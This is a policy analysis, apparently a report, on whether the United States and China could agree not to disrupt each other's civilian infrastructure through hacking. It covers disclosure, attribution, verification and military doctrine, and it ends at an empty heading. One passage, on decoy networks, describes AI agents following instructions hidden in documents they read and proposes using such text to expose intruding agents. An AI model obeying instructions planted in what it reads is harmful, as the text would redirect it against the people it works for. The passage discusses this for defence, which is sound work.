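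Goldwasser is probably right about the research, and the companies are probably right to withhold their methods for now. A maker can often fix an ordinary flaw with one update, but a weakness in an algorithm affects everyone who uses it, and replacing it may take years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If so, the methods might not stay secret until the companies are safe, let alone the utilities. A pause in the research would also stop the people best placed to find the next weakness before an attacker does.

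A first-look rule would make the American system more like China's. The NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, would hear about weaknesses before the public did. The rule would be much narrower than China's, since it would cover only cryptography. But American diplomats would find it harder to object to Beijing's 48-hour rule, and Beijing would have no way to know whether the NSA was fixing a weakness or exploiting it.

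### Rules the two countries could share

The most promising shared rule would require each government to report any flaw it finds in equipment made for power and water systems, such as industrial controllers and the relays that protect power lines. These devices hold few secrets, so spies would lose little. Some manufacturers sell to utilities in both countries, so one report could protect both. The armed forces would lose the most, since they might want to use the flaws in a war.

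The rule would not have kept Volt Typhoon out, because the group usually got in through firewalls, routers and VPN devices. Extending it to those products would protect utilities much better. But government ministries and armies use the same products, and neither country's spies would willingly give up such a useful way in.

If the NSA reported a flaw to a manufacturer that sells in China, the 48-hour rule might require the company to tell MIIT before it had a fix. The security ministry could then learn how to attack American utilities that use the same device. Beijing could promise to share reports about listed equipment only with people who would help fix it, but Washington would have no good way to check that promise. Neither government would have a good way to check which flaws the other still kept.

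A time limit would be simpler to write. Each government could keep a flaw in any product secret for six months and would then have to report it. At RAND's rate, someone else would have about a 3 percent chance of finding the flaw within that time. At the hypothetical 50 percent, the chance would be 29 percent, so the right limit depends on the actual rate, which nobody currently knows. Agencies could also evade the limit by buying flaws from sellers who insist on secrecy, unless the two governments closed that exception.

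These problems are good reasons to leave stockpiles out of a first pledge. Each country could still adopt the rule on power and water equipment on its own. The American review board could disclose every flaw in such equipment by default, including flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements. The United States would benefit even if China did nothing, provided that utilities could install the fixes before attackers learned about the flaws. American agencies should therefore give manufacturers and utilities time to prepare before anyone publishes the details.

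## Can violations be traced and restraint be verified?

Investigators can often work out which government was behind an intrusion, but this may take months, and the best evidence is often secret. Verifying that a government is keeping its commitment is harder, because a network may contain intruders that nobody has detected. The United States and China could not verify a pledge on hacking the way the Cold War rivals verified limits on missiles. They could still agree on how to handle complaints and focus on harm that a victim would notice.

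### From a strange login to a named government

Investigators look for the machines an attack came from, the people who operated them, and the party ultimately responsible. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) treats ultimate responsibility as largely a legal and political question.

If a circuit breaker at a power company opens for no apparent reason, the company must first establish whether an attack caused it. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a technical fault can look like an attack and an attack like a fault. Iran seems at first to have mistaken Stuxnet's damage for ordinary malfunctions. Investigators who find malicious software or an unauthorized login can be highly confident that someone broke in, but they can't conclude much from the fault alone.

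Network records may show which machine connected to the company. Investigators can often identify that machine with high confidence, but it may be a hijacked router in a dentist's office.

Investigators identify hackers by comparing an intrusion with earlier ones, since hackers reuse code, servers and habits. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study sponsored by Microsoft, gives an example from the Bangladesh Bank theft. The malware's writers had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" and "already" as "alreay", and the same mistakes in another attack would suggest the same writers. One match proves little, but after several linked intrusions investigators can be fairly confident that they are dealing with one group. However, security companies don't always agree on which intrusions belong to that group. FireEye, CrowdStrike and Microsoft tracked a group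 as APT28, Fancy Bear and Strontium respectively, relying on overlapping but not identical evidence.

Tying a group to an organisation takes more work. Mandiant's 2013 report on the Chinese army's Unit 61398 remains a good public example. The company traced break-ins at 141 or more organisations over seven years to four large networks in China. It located the buildings where it thought the hackers worked and named three people it connected with them. It concluded that the Chinese government employed the group or at least knew about it. China's defence ministry replied that hackers can steal internet addresses, which is true but doesn't easily explain seven years of consistent activity.

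The hardest question is whether a government ordered an operation, and answering it often depends on spying. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016) cites a news report that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks before the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. Officials with that access may be highly confident in their answer, but outsiders who see only the technical evidence should usually be moderately confident at most.

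Analysts can also reason from what a government tolerates. Levite and colleagues argue that in a closely policed country, hackers who keep operating despite repeated foreign complaints probably have at least the state's acquiescence. Their continued activity is good evidence that the government lets them operate, but weaker evidence that it chose a particular target.

Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, call attribution "an exercise in minimising uncertainty". A pledge would therefore be useless if it required certainty about who was responsible for an attack before anyone could complain.

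### What weakens the evidence

Contractors make it harder to connect hackers with a government. An agency can give a company tools, let it choose its victims, and later say that it went too far. According to American prosecutors, the two APT10 hackers charged in 2018 worked for a company in Tianjin. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) says private companies are becoming more involved in American offensive operations, so Beijing may soon have the same difficulty tracing attacks to Washington. A pledge could reduce the problem by making each government answerable for anyone it pays or equips to hack.

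Relay networks of hijacked devices hide where an attack began. Investigators may need records from every device in the chain, and home routers keep few records. Volt Typhoon now discards each chain after one use, so investigators may have nothing left to examine.

Tools are also poor evidence once several groups have them. Investigators have found variants of BlackEnergy, the program used in the 2015 Ukrainian intrusions, in attacks on several countries since 2008. Hackers can also plant false clues. In April 2015, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State slogans on its social media accounts, and many people blamed the Islamic State. By June, FireEye had traced the attack to APT28, a hacking group widely linked to the Russian government. Two months is quick for an investigation, but a president deciding how to respond to a blackout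 would need an answer much sooner.

AI agents could remove some of the clues that people leave, because an agent can work at any hour, write new code for each victim and spell correctly. Csernatoni and Pawlak also expect attribution to become more vulnerable to false signals that machines generate, including by mistake.

An investigator can learn almost nothing about who used a model from knowing which country made it, because hackers can run their agents on another country's model or service. APT28, a Russian hacking group, used a data-stealing program against Ukrainian targets that sent queries to an open model through Hugging Face, an American company. Anyone following that traffic would have reached the American service before the Russian hackers. If Bessent was right about the French grocery stores, Iranian hackers did something similar with a Chinese model.

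Hackers may even be able to work through someone else's agent. In early 2026 Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, accidentally exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which agents use to identify themselves. About 17,000 people controlled the agents, and a thief with the tokens could presumably have impersonated any agent on the site.

### How much proof should an accuser give?

Under one of the eleven UN norms of 2015, governments should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. The norm sets no standard of proof and doesn't require anyone to publish evidence. The UN report containing the norms adds that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusers should substantiate their claims. During the talks on that report,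 China and Russia objected to Washington's growing willingness to "name and shame" state hackers, according to Segal (2022).

China still demands proof. In Levite and colleagues' collection, the Shanghai scholar Lu Chuanying complains that American accusers withhold critical details to protect their sources, and that accuser and accused have no agreed standard of evidence. But he expects a government to deny that its spies were involved "no matter how compelling the evidence may be", so more evidence is unlikely to produce a confession.

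The American reply in the same collection is that Beijing controls its networks closely enough to know whether an accusation is true, and that no country would reveal its best sources. This is a fair answer to Beijing, which can question its own hackers, but a weak one for a third country that Washington is asking to join in sanctions, because that country cannot check the accusation that way.

Eichensehr (2020) argues that international law should require accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check their claims. She wrote that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were blocking such standards. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that only some official accusations mentioned evidence and that few stated a level of confidence. A pledge could at least require accusers to state how confident they are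 and what kinds of evidence they have, which would rarely expose a source.

### Who could investigate?

In May 2015, Harold and colleagues suggested to Chinese experts in Beijing that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure. Experts from universities, think tanks, the military and state bodies all liked the idea. They were less comfortable with a ban on spying on infrastructure, though they didn't reject it outright.

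Attribution was the main obstacle to agreement. The Chinese experts believed that the United States could catch China cheating but that China could not catch the United States. If so, a mutual promise would restrict China more than the United States.

Harold and colleagues considered three remedies:

- **A joint fact-finding body.** Each government would find it harder to dismiss a conclusion that its own experts had helped to reach. But Chinese members might not be free to blame their own government, and China might fear that the Americans would dominate.
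- **A body with more countries.** This would dilute American influence, although Beijing might regard many of the other experts as friends of Washington.
- **Sharing attribution methods.** The United States would help China improve its methods, and China would give more weight to American evidence in return. There is a nuclear precedent, since Washington encouraged other countries to adopt devices that prevent the unauthorised use of their weapons.

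The Chinese experts responded well to the offer of shared methods. Sharing them would risk teaching China how to hide better, but the RAND researchers thought this would make only a modest difference because China denied responsibility anyway. That argument was more persuasive in 2015 than it would be under a pledge with penalties, because the United States would then need evidence that could persuade its allies as well as Beijing.

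The interviews are good evidence that Chinese experts would discuss a pledge seriously, but weak evidence that Beijing would sign one. They are also old, and the gap in ability may have narrowed since then, as China's Ministry of State Security now publishes detailed accusations of its own, such as the one about the national time centre.

Davis and colleagues prefer a body without governments, because governments hide evidence, accuse each other for political reasons, and would steer investigators away from their own operations. The body would have 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research organisations around the world. A small team would investigate when a victim asked for help, and other members would challenge its findings. The body would publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any dissent, but would not recommend a punishment.

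Such a body could help third countries decide whom to believe. But governments could still influence it without being members. The study lists the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as possible sources of experts, and their employees would take a serious risk by signing a finding against China's Ministry of State Security. American companies with government contracts could face pressure too. The study acknowledges that some cases can't be solved without government intelligence. The body would probably do best with large attacks that leave evidence in many networks, and worst with a single stealthy intrusion.

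Lu proposes an investigating body under the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But that agency's inspectors can measure uranium, and there is nothing comparable to measure in hacking tools.

### Why nobody can count hacking tools

Under Cold War treaties, each side could count the other's missiles, which are large, slow to build and often visible to satellites. Borghard and Lonergan (2018) explain in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* why this doesn't work for hacking tools. A government can copy code, so it could delete a tool in front of inspectors and restore it later. The number of tools is also a poor measure of strength, because some work only against one target and only if the hackers already have access to it. Skill is a better measure, but it is hard to limit by treaty. New techniques can also appear so suddenly that a list of banned ones might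 be out of date before anyone signed it.

Inspectors would need access almost everywhere, since people can write malicious software on nearly any computer. With that much access, inspectors would learn the weaknesses of the networks they were checking, which their governments could use to break in.

Governments can't safely rely on spying to verify compliance. A satellite can photograph a missile silo from orbit, but a government that wants to look inside a foreign network has to hack it. If the owners found the intruder, they couldn't tell whether it was checking compliance, stealing secrets or preparing an attack, so the search for violations could cause the crisis that the agreement was meant to prevent.

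The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* is more hopeful. American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but better sensors helped arms control only once people had new ideas about how to structure agreements. The lesson for a pledge is to forbid acts a victim can detect. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports a compatible conclusion from Helene Pleil and her colleagues, who found that traditional arms control doesn't fit cyber tools. Pleil suggested regulating how governments use the tools instead.

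Limits on AI training might be easier to verify than limits on hacking. Training a leading model takes a large data centre with thousands of chips, which satellites and sales records can help reveal. Running a finished model takes much less hardware, as GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap runs through the UK's test network showed. Counting chips could therefore show whether a country was able to build powerful agents, but not whether it was sending them into power companies' networks.

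Csernatoni and Pawlak describe newer proposals to give agents hard-to-forge cryptographic identities and to keep records of their actions that outsiders could audit. These could make commercial agents easier to trace. But like Mundie's monitoring plan, they would reveal little about a spy agency running unregistered agents on its own computers.

### What would an accusation or a quiet year prove?

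Suppose a government has a 10 percent chance of breaking the pledge in a given year. If it does, the other side detects the violation 30 percent of the time. If it doesn't, the other side still has a 5 percent chance of falsely accusing it, perhaps because criminals broke in or someone planted false clues. Nobody knows the real figures.

Over 1,000 such years, the government would break the pledge in 100, and its rival would detect 30 of the violations. In the 900 years when the government kept the pledge, its rival would still accuse it 45 times. Only 30 of the 75 accusations, or 40 percent, would be correct. The rival would make no accusation in the other 925 years, but the government would have broken the pledge in 70 of them. The absence of an accusation therefore lowers the chance of a violation only from 10 percent to 7.6 percent.

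| Assumptions | Chance that an accusation is right | Chance of a violation despite silence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40% | 7.6% |
| Detection rises from 30% to 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | 77% | 7.3% |
| The prior chance of a violation is 50%, not 10% | 86% | 42% |

Better detection makes it much more reassuring when no violations are found, while fewer false alarms mainly make accusations more believable. A ban on causing blackouts would be closer to the 90 percent case, because a victim would almost certainly notice one, whereas a ban on secret access would be closer to the 30 percent case, or worse.

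People who reason correctly from the same evidence can still disagree about whether a violation occurred, because their conclusions depend heavily on how likely they thought it was beforehand. An American official who started out thinking a violation 50 percent likely would be 86 percent sure after an accusation. A neutral diplomat who started at 10 percent would still think the accusation more likely wrong than right.

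If a second, independent team with the same error rates also blamed the government, the chance that the accusation was right would rise from 40 to 80 percent. A team that had only read the first team's report would add very little. This is the best argument for an independent body, and a reason not to count allies' signatures on an American finding as separate confirmations.

A pledge can deter violations even if they often go undetected. Harold and colleagues note that investigators don't need to detect most intrusions, as long as they catch some with little doubt about who cheated. If the chance of detection were 30 percent each year, independent of earlier years, a government that cheated for five years would have an 83 percent chance of getting caught at least once. In practice the chance may be lower, because hackers who evade a defender's tools in the first year will probably evade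 the same tools in the second.

### What could partly replace inspection?

A government could remove its hackers on request. Levite and colleagues suggest that the victim complain privately and that the suspected government investigate, report back and describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. If the government showed no good will within a set time, the victim could go public. Their collection compares this private channel to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes fatally. The agreement let officials complain through naval attachés and review incidents at annual meetings, and such encounters are now much rarer.

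If intruders repeatedly left soon after complaints made only to Beijing, Beijing would probably have some control over the hackers, whatever it said in public. But an intruder might return the next day with a stolen password, so the two governments would need to track both how quickly intruders left and how often the same victims were breached again. Each complaint would also reveal something about what the victim could detect, so governments might save complaints for the systems that mattered most.

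Sharing forensic evidence would let the accused government, and perhaps outsiders, check a claim for themselves. The victim could hand over malware samples, internet addresses and login records. Mandiant published more than 3,000 such clues in 2013 but acknowledged that publishing them would shorten their useful life, since hackers change tools once defenders know them. The evidence can help establish what happened in one network but reveals little about where the hackers have gone since. It would be most useful for persuading other countries.

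AI laboratories can provide evidence that victims don't have. When hackers use a model on a company's servers, the company can record their requests, the model's actions and the accounts they used. Anthropic reconstructed the 2025 campaign this way. Google has reported that state-backed hackers from China, Iran and North Korea misused its Gemini model for scouting, phishing and help with extracting data. OpenAI has reported similar misuse.

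As in the 2025 case, such logs are better evidence of what an account's users did than of who they were, since hackers can use false names or stolen accounts. Beijing could also object to being asked to trust an American company's private records. An outside auditor could examine the records if the company could protect its other customers' data.

Logs are least useful for showing restraint. If misuse of Claude fell after a pledge, the hackers might have stopped, or they might have downloaded a model and continued on their own computers.

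Decoy facilities could catch some of those hackers. A decoy is a fake network made to look like a small waterworks or power company to attract intruders. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to be there, so false alarms should be rare, and its operators can watch an intruder without endangering real water or power supplies. Decoys might also expose AI agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how an agent may follow instructions hidden in a document it reads, so a decoy's files could contain text meant to make an agent reveal itself.

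A decoy doesn't solve attribution, because the intruder may still come through a hijacked router. Careful hackers may also recognise the decoy. A government could argue that breaking into a decoy waterworks doesn't violate a pledge to protect real ones, so the pledge would have to cover attempts.

Decoys would be more useful in large numbers, because they could reveal a decline in intrusions even if some continued. If hackers using a known group's methods broke into 40 of 500 decoys in the year before a pledge and 10 in the year after, that would be some evidence of restraint. It would not be proof, since the hackers might have changed their methods or learned to spot the decoys. The United States could start counting now, without Beijing's agreement, to establish a baseline before any pledge.

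## Is a pledge compatible with US cyber doctrine?

A promise not to disrupt Chinese civilian infrastructure in peacetime would fit American military doctrine fairly well, since the Pentagon endorsed a similar UN rule in 2018. A promise to stay out of that infrastructure altogether would not fit, because American forces prepare for war partly by getting into foreign networks beforehand. They would also have to give up any access they already have.

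### What American hackers may do in foreign networks

Persistent engagement is the US military doctrine of continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace, including inside foreign networks. It dates from early 2018, when US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, published a vision statement titled *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. The command argued that it could "influence and shape adversary behavior" by operating all the time. Its head, Paul Nakasone, wrote the next year that American hackers could not work "episodically" and had to "take this fight to the enemy".

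The Department of Defense (2018) used the phrase "defend forward" in the public summary of its cyber strategy to mean disrupting an attack at its source, even if the attack would fall well short of war. If Chinese hackers were preparing to attack an American utility from a rented server abroad, for example, Cyber Command could break into the server and delete their tools first.

In the same summary, the department said it would "prepare military cyber capabilities to be used in the event of crisis or conflict". It did not explain how, but hackers can rarely disrupt a foreign power grid at short notice unless they already have access. A Lawfare analysis took the wording to cover targets that the United States "holds at risk", meaning that it keeps the ability to disrupt them. *Sec. 394* of the U.S. Code, which Congress amended in 2018, includes cyber operations under an approved military plan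 "in anticipation of hostilities". American policy therefore seems to permit, as Trump has more or less said, much the same thing that Washington accuses Volt Typhoon of doing.

The Trump administration also made cyber operations easier to approve that year. In August it scrapped an Obama-era directive that required several agencies to review them. Critics said the review caused needless delay, while its defenders valued it as a way to think through an attack's consequences, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. Under the replacement, known as NSPM-13, the president can delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for urgent operations. Congress waited more than 17 months to read it, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

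Congress separately authorised "appropriate and proportional" action in foreign networks against an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, as C4ISRNET's *It's a new era for cyber operations but questions remain* (2018) reported. An American official could argue that Volt Typhoon already meets this test, if break-ins count as attacks.

### What changed in 2026

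The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) keeps this approach. The first of its six pillars, "Shape Adversary Behavior", takes its name almost word for word from Cyber Command's 2018 vision. The administration promises to use "the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations, defeat attackers before they get into American networks, and respond outside cyberspace too. Each pillar mirrors earlier policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

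The commitment to AI agents is newer. The administration wants to adopt them quickly, but "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". It also promises to use diplomacy so that agentic AI advances "global stability". American negotiators could cite both phrases to support a clause on keeping agents under control. However, the strategy has no rule about how closely a person must supervise an agent. In June the White House pressed the national security agencies to move faster on AI and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

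The 2026 strategy also omits a useful endorsement from 2018, when the Department of Defense listed a prohibition on "damaging civilian critical infrastructure during peacetime" among the UN principles it supported. That wording is broader than the UN norm, which applies only when the damage also violates international law. The omission may mean little in such a short document, but Chinese negotiators would probably want the United States to repeat the endorsement.

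They might also ask what Washington means by peacetime. Early in 2026, Cyber Command reportedly helped American special forces capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Ferren writes in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that Trump said the operation blacked out much of Caracas. It isn't clear how much of the blackout hacking caused. But the two countries were not in a declared war, so a pledge that applied "in peacetime" would have to specify when peacetime ends.

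In August, Trump ordered a programme that lets approved American security companies hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision. Officials must approve every operation in writing, and each company must post a $1 million bond, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The programme doesn't cover operations against governments. But some Chinese hackers work for state contractors, and an American firm that mistook a contractor for a criminal gang could cause a dispute between the two governments.

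### Which operations would a pledge affect?

Suppose the pledge forbade disrupting civilian services in peacetime but did not mention access. American operations would then fall into three groups.

| Effect of the pledge | Operations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | Spying on Chinese ministries; cleaning infected American routers; deleting attackers' tools from their own servers | No Chinese civilian loses a service |
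| Forbids them | Blacking out a Chinese city or stopping its trains, including as punishment for spying | Civilians lose a service they depend on |
| Leaves room for dispute | Keeping access to a Chinese grid as a deterrent; sending an AI agent to map a utility; disabling a hacker's server inside a telecoms company | Nothing has failed yet, or the operation might affect bystanders |

Most of the known American operations against Chinese hackers belong to the first group. Segal lists several in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. In 2024 the United States disabled a network of thousands of hijacked devices, and in 2025 it removed malware from more than 4,000 American computers. It could have done both under a pledge.

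Defending forward could still break the pledge by accident. If a Chinese hacking group rented a server in a telecoms company's data centre, Cyber Command could disable that server without breaking the pledge. But shutting down the whole data centre could cut off hospitals' phone lines, which would disrupt a protected service even though Cyber Command meant only to stop an attack. The pledge would require commanders to choose the narrower method.

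US access to Chinese grids is the hardest case. American officials could say that it deters Beijing from attacking American grids, but it can do so only if Beijing believes it exists, and an official who described it in any detail would help Chinese defenders find and remove it. Beijing already says that the United States has pre-positioned in Chinese infrastructure, so it may be deterred whether or not the access is real. The United States could also answer a blackout with sanctions or conventional forces. The access would be more valuable in a war, which is probably the main reason commanders would want to keep it.

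### Can the two countries reach limits without an agreement?

*Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) argues that rivals can set limits without negotiating them. Michael Fischerkeller is at a research institute that works for the Pentagon, and Richard Harknett is a former scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command. They borrow their argument from the economist Thomas Schelling. Writing about the Cold War in 1960, Schelling argued that countries that deeply distrust each other still share an interest in avoiding war by accident. Each can act in a recognisable pattern, watch what the other refrains from doing, and come to expect the same restraint in future. He called this tacit bargaining.

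Fischerkeller and Harknett believe that most hacking already takes place within an "agreed competition", in which states look for advantages but avoid war. They expect repeated contact to gradually show each side what the other will tolerate. They think the 2015 Obama–Xi pledge failed because explicit negotiation was the wrong method for this kind of rivalry, not because American diplomats bargained badly. In a longer paper with the same title, Fischerkeller (2018) adds that a country with a lasting advantage has a reason to show restraint, since a rival in steady decline might turn to force.

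Their account of the 2015 pledge is open to doubt. Recorded Chinese hacking stayed low for about two years after the pledge, and other causes can explain why theft resumed. A bigger difficulty is that tacit bargaining requires each side to see what the other does. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden in some American networks for at least five years. When hackers hide that well, the victim can't tell whether the other side is holding back or just hiding, and it can't infer a limit from operations it never discovers.

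The two countries may also have reached a tacit understanding that Washington dislikes. Neither is known to have caused a blackout in the other, but both appear to have concluded that they can break into the other's networks and wait there without suffering much for it. If so, a pledge against disruption would only put that understanding in writing, while a ban on access would have to overturn it. Fischerkeller and Harknett, the best-known defenders of persistent engagement, expect some tacit understandings to become formal agreements later, so even their argument is compatible with a pledge.

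Another objection is that Beijing could adopt the same doctrine. Lawfare's *Initiative Persistence and the Consequence for Cyber Norms* discusses a thought experiment by the security scholar Herb Lin about what would happen to international norms if other powers also defended forward. China says that the NSA hacked its national time centre. By American logic, Chinese hackers could enter an American cloud company's network to stop the next such operation at its source. Washington would find that hard to accept, which is a reason for the two countries to agree on systems that neither may disrupt while defending forward.

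### Does constant contact lead to escalation?

Jason Healey, the former government strategist, and the political scientist Robert Jervis think the answer depends on how tense relations already are. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis 2020) describes four mechanisms. Hacking can release pressure by giving leaders an option short of force. It can also spark a conflict, and countries may use more powerful cyberweapons as the stakes rise. In the fourth mechanism, the escalation inversion, the conditions that keep hacking contained in calm times reverse in a crisis and make it more dangerous, so years of uneventful contact would be a poor guide to what happens in a crisis.

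In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Cato Institute, 2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber actions between 2000 and 2016. They found that attacks generally did not provoke further attacks, but did not deter them either. But they warned that the Trump administration's new policies could make escalation more likely without making American operations more effective.

This is moderate evidence that ordinary hacking does not lead to war, but weak evidence about persistent engagement, because the data end before Cyber Command adopted it. Researchers can also count only the operations that became public. And a record with no wars does not rule out a real risk. If each of 200 operations had carried a 1.5 percent risk of leading to war, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance that none did. A country that used AI agents to run thousands of operations would have much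 more reason to worry about a risk of that size.

CSIS ran several exercises that simulated attacks on the United States (report reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2025). The players wanted to punish the attacker without starting a full-scale war. In the China and Russia scenarios, uncertainty about who was responsible kept them from retaliating quickly, and one player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against". This is mildly reassuring about how officials might behave under pressure, though the players faced no real casualties or angry voters.

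Fischerkeller himself is cautious about using cyber operations in a crisis. He writes in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* (2021) that no two nuclear-armed countries of similar strength have used them against each other in a military crisis, and that existing research gives no basis for confidence that doing so would be safe. He and Healey disagree about everyday competition, but their views on crises are close. A pledge would be most useful if it kept both countries' hackers away from the most dangerous targets before a crisis began.

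### Can threats support a pledge?

The UN norms and the 2015 pledge set no penalties, so a new pledge would probably depend on each side's threat to punish violations. American officials call this "imposing costs," and it has a mixed record.

The threat of sanctions probably helped to get Xi's promise in 2015, and Biden's warnings to Russia over ransomware in 2021 probably contributed to the REvil arrests. But neither threat changed behaviour for long.

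Washington has recently held back from carrying out its threats against China. Ferren reports in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* that by December 2025 the administration had paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon to avoid disrupting trade talks. CNAS (2025) argued that month that the United States could hardly ask Asian allies, who have far less leverage over Beijing, to confront Chinese hacking when it would not accept the consequences of doing so itself. Beijing could reasonably conclude that a trade deal protects it from punishment for espionage. It might not expect the same protection if it caused a blackout, which would anger the American public much more.

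Ferren writes that indictments and sanctions on front companies do China no meaningful harm, and that only broader measures, such as export controls or restrictions on market access, could change its behaviour. But a president is least likely to use those, because they hurt American companies too. A partial solution would be to agree on a benefit that lapses automatically after a serious violation unless the president decides to restore it. He would then have to publicly defend forgiving China, instead of quietly declining to punish it. He could still restore the benefit, though, and someone would first have to decide that a violation had occurred.

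Besides imposing sanctions, the US could influence Beijing by making its own infrastructure harder to attack. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. They still want more credible penalties, but alongside mandatory security standards and better defences. Chinese planners would lose less by promising not to cause a long blackout if those measures made them doubt that they could.

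### What would Washington give up, and what could it ask for?

A ban on disruption would remove the United States' option of turning off Chinese civilian services in peacetime, which it is not known to have used. Commanders would also lose some of the freedom they gained in 2018. If an officer with delegated authority could approve an operation that might black out a Chinese city, he could break the president's promise without the president knowing. The White House should therefore require the president's own approval for any operation that might disrupt a protected system. This would slow a few operations, but the August programme for private companies already requires approval for each operation.

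The United States would give up much more under a ban on access than under a ban on disruption. Ferren describes American access to Chinese networks as scarce, because China filters traffic at its borders, enforces strict security laws and increasingly uses its own technology. American hackers would need a long time to replace any access they gave up. China would probably have to leave more networks than the United States would, but its hackers could return more easily, since many American utilities are poorly defended. Neither side could check that the other had left. These are good reasons for Washington to start with a ban on disruption, even though it would not require Volt Typhoon to leave the networks it has already entered.

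In return, Washington could ask Beijing to accept that taking down hackers' own servers does not violate the pledge. Otherwise China could describe every such operation as an attack on its telecoms industry. Washington could also propose a mutual version of Vish's red line, in which each country removes hackers from the other's small civilian utilities after a private complaint. The United States would lose little of military value by giving up access to a small Chinese waterworks, and towns like Littleton would gain some protection.

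Timing may favour the United States. Ferren and colleagues believe it leads China in AI by only months, and Beijing may offer more while it still fears American models. But Washington would first need negotiators. The State Department's cyber bureau, created in 2022 to run this kind of diplomacy, no longer exists as a single office. Ferren reports that the administration scattered its parts across the department, fired nearly a dozen of its staff and left the ambassador's post empty.

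## Would a pledge survive a crisis over Taiwan?

A general promise not to disrupt civilian infrastructure would probably not survive a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. It might fail even in the weeks before one, when an attack on American ports and railways could help China most. A narrower promise to spare hospitals and water supplies would have a better chance, because neither military would gain much by breaking it.

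### What each side could gain

Chinese forces would start roughly 100 miles from Taiwan, while many American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. Hackers could delay troops and munitions by stopping the cranes at a West Coast port. In CSIS's *Cyberattack on Civilian Critical Infrastructures in a Taiwan Scenario*, James Lewis expects China to target power stations, the pipelines and railways that serve them, and logistics and communications networks, especially near bases in California, Hawaii and Washington State. He sees little military value in most other targets. Water may be an exception, because electricity and telecoms depend on it.

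China might also hope to weaken American support for a war. In 2024, US intelligence agencies warned that if Beijing thought a major conflict was imminent, it would consider attacking American infrastructure to slow decisions in Washington, cause "societal panic" and interfere with military deployment (Rovner, 2024, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once?*). Such an attack would come before the war, when a peacetime pledge would still apply.

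The United States could use similar attacks to slow a blockade or invasion. Chinese troops would need ports, railways and electricity to load their ships, and Lewis notes that American forces have attacked comparable targets in past wars. Little is publicly known about any American plans to do this in China, though the Pentagon's reported interest in Chinese power grids would be consistent with them.

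Thorne and Haver, in *From Coercion to Invasion*, studied several Chinese military textbooks for senior officers and found a strong preference for striking first, to disrupt an enemy's information systems and seize the initiative. They expect a blockade of Taiwan or a landing there to involve such attacks early on. The textbooks are not official war plans, and their emphasis has changed over time. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* contrasts older advice to strike first with a 2013 text that made protecting China's own networks the fundamental objective.

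The textbooks also use one word, *weishe*, both for deterring an opponent and for forcing it to change course. Most of them apply the idea only to preventing or answering cyberattacks. But Chinese leaders who applied it more broadly might see a brief cyberattack on an American port as a warning that could prevent a war, while American leaders might see it as the start of one. Cunningham argues in *Strategic Substitution* that China has wanted cyberweapons for this kind of leverage since 1999, when the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

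Analysts disagree about how much the attacks would achieve. In March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. It expected "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport if a war came and the United States intervened. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) argue that the agencies understated the cyber risk.

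Rovner, a political scientist at American University, is more sceptical of the attacks' value. Defenders pay closer attention in a crisis, and a large operation is harder to hide because it needs many people. He expects Americans to judge a war mainly by the fighting, and thinks a blackout could make them demand revenge instead of peace. This is a strong argument that the attacks would not break public resolve, but a weaker one that they would not delay a fleet, because losing a port for a few days could matter even if engineers then repaired everything.

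### When does peacetime end?

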